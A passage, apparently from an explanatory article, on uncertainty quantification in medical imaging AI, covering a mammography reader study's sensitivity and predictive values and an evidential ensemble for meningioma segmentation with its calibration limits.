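| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With uncertainty zones | 95% (93% in the article's summary) | 94.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader finds, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who have no cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears) did not differ significantly, and that the system needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

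The predictive values would be very different in ordinary screening. The radiologist's negative readings were wrong a third of the time, which implies that the study included many cancers, roughly half of the cases if specificity was about 75%. If five women in 1,000 had cancer and the sensitivities stayed the same, the negative predictive value would be 99.7% for the radiologist alone and 99.97% with the zones. The gain in sensitivity would matter more, since missed cancers would fall from 1.9 to 0.25 per 1,000 women, but radiologists may read differently when cancers are rare. Hall does not explain how the system computes its uncertainty, so there is no basis for calling it Bayesian.

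In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble to outline meningiomas, a type of brain tumour, on 1,655 scans from 788 patients. They tested it on 68 scans from 43 other patients and then on 353 patients from outside the original data. The median Dice coefficient, an accuracy measure equal to twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes, was 0.93 on the first test and 0.92 on the second. The uncertain areas also matched the regions that neuroradiologists found ambiguous.

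Each network in the ensemble is evidential, which usually means that it outputs an amount of evidence for each class at each point of the scan. Evidence of 8 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue gives a tumour probability of 0.9. No evidence for either class gives a probability of 0.5 with a wide distribution around it, while evidence of 40 for each gives 0.5 with a narrow distribution. The formula for these distributions comes from Bayesian statistics, but the network learns how much evidence to output rather than deriving it from a posterior over its weights. Guennoun and colleagues therefore call the two parts of the uncertainty "aleatoric-like and epistemic-like".

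The intervals for tumour volume appeared well calibrated, but 68 scans allow only a rough check. Some patients contributed more than one scan, and even if all the scans were independent, the measured coverage of a 95% interval would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Doctors who monitor a tumour also need to know whether it has grown between two scans. If each volume has an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm³ and the errors are independent, the error in the measured growth has a standard deviation of 1.4 cm³. If the model makes the same error on both scans, the errors cancel. Separate intervals for the two scans cannot distinguish these cases.
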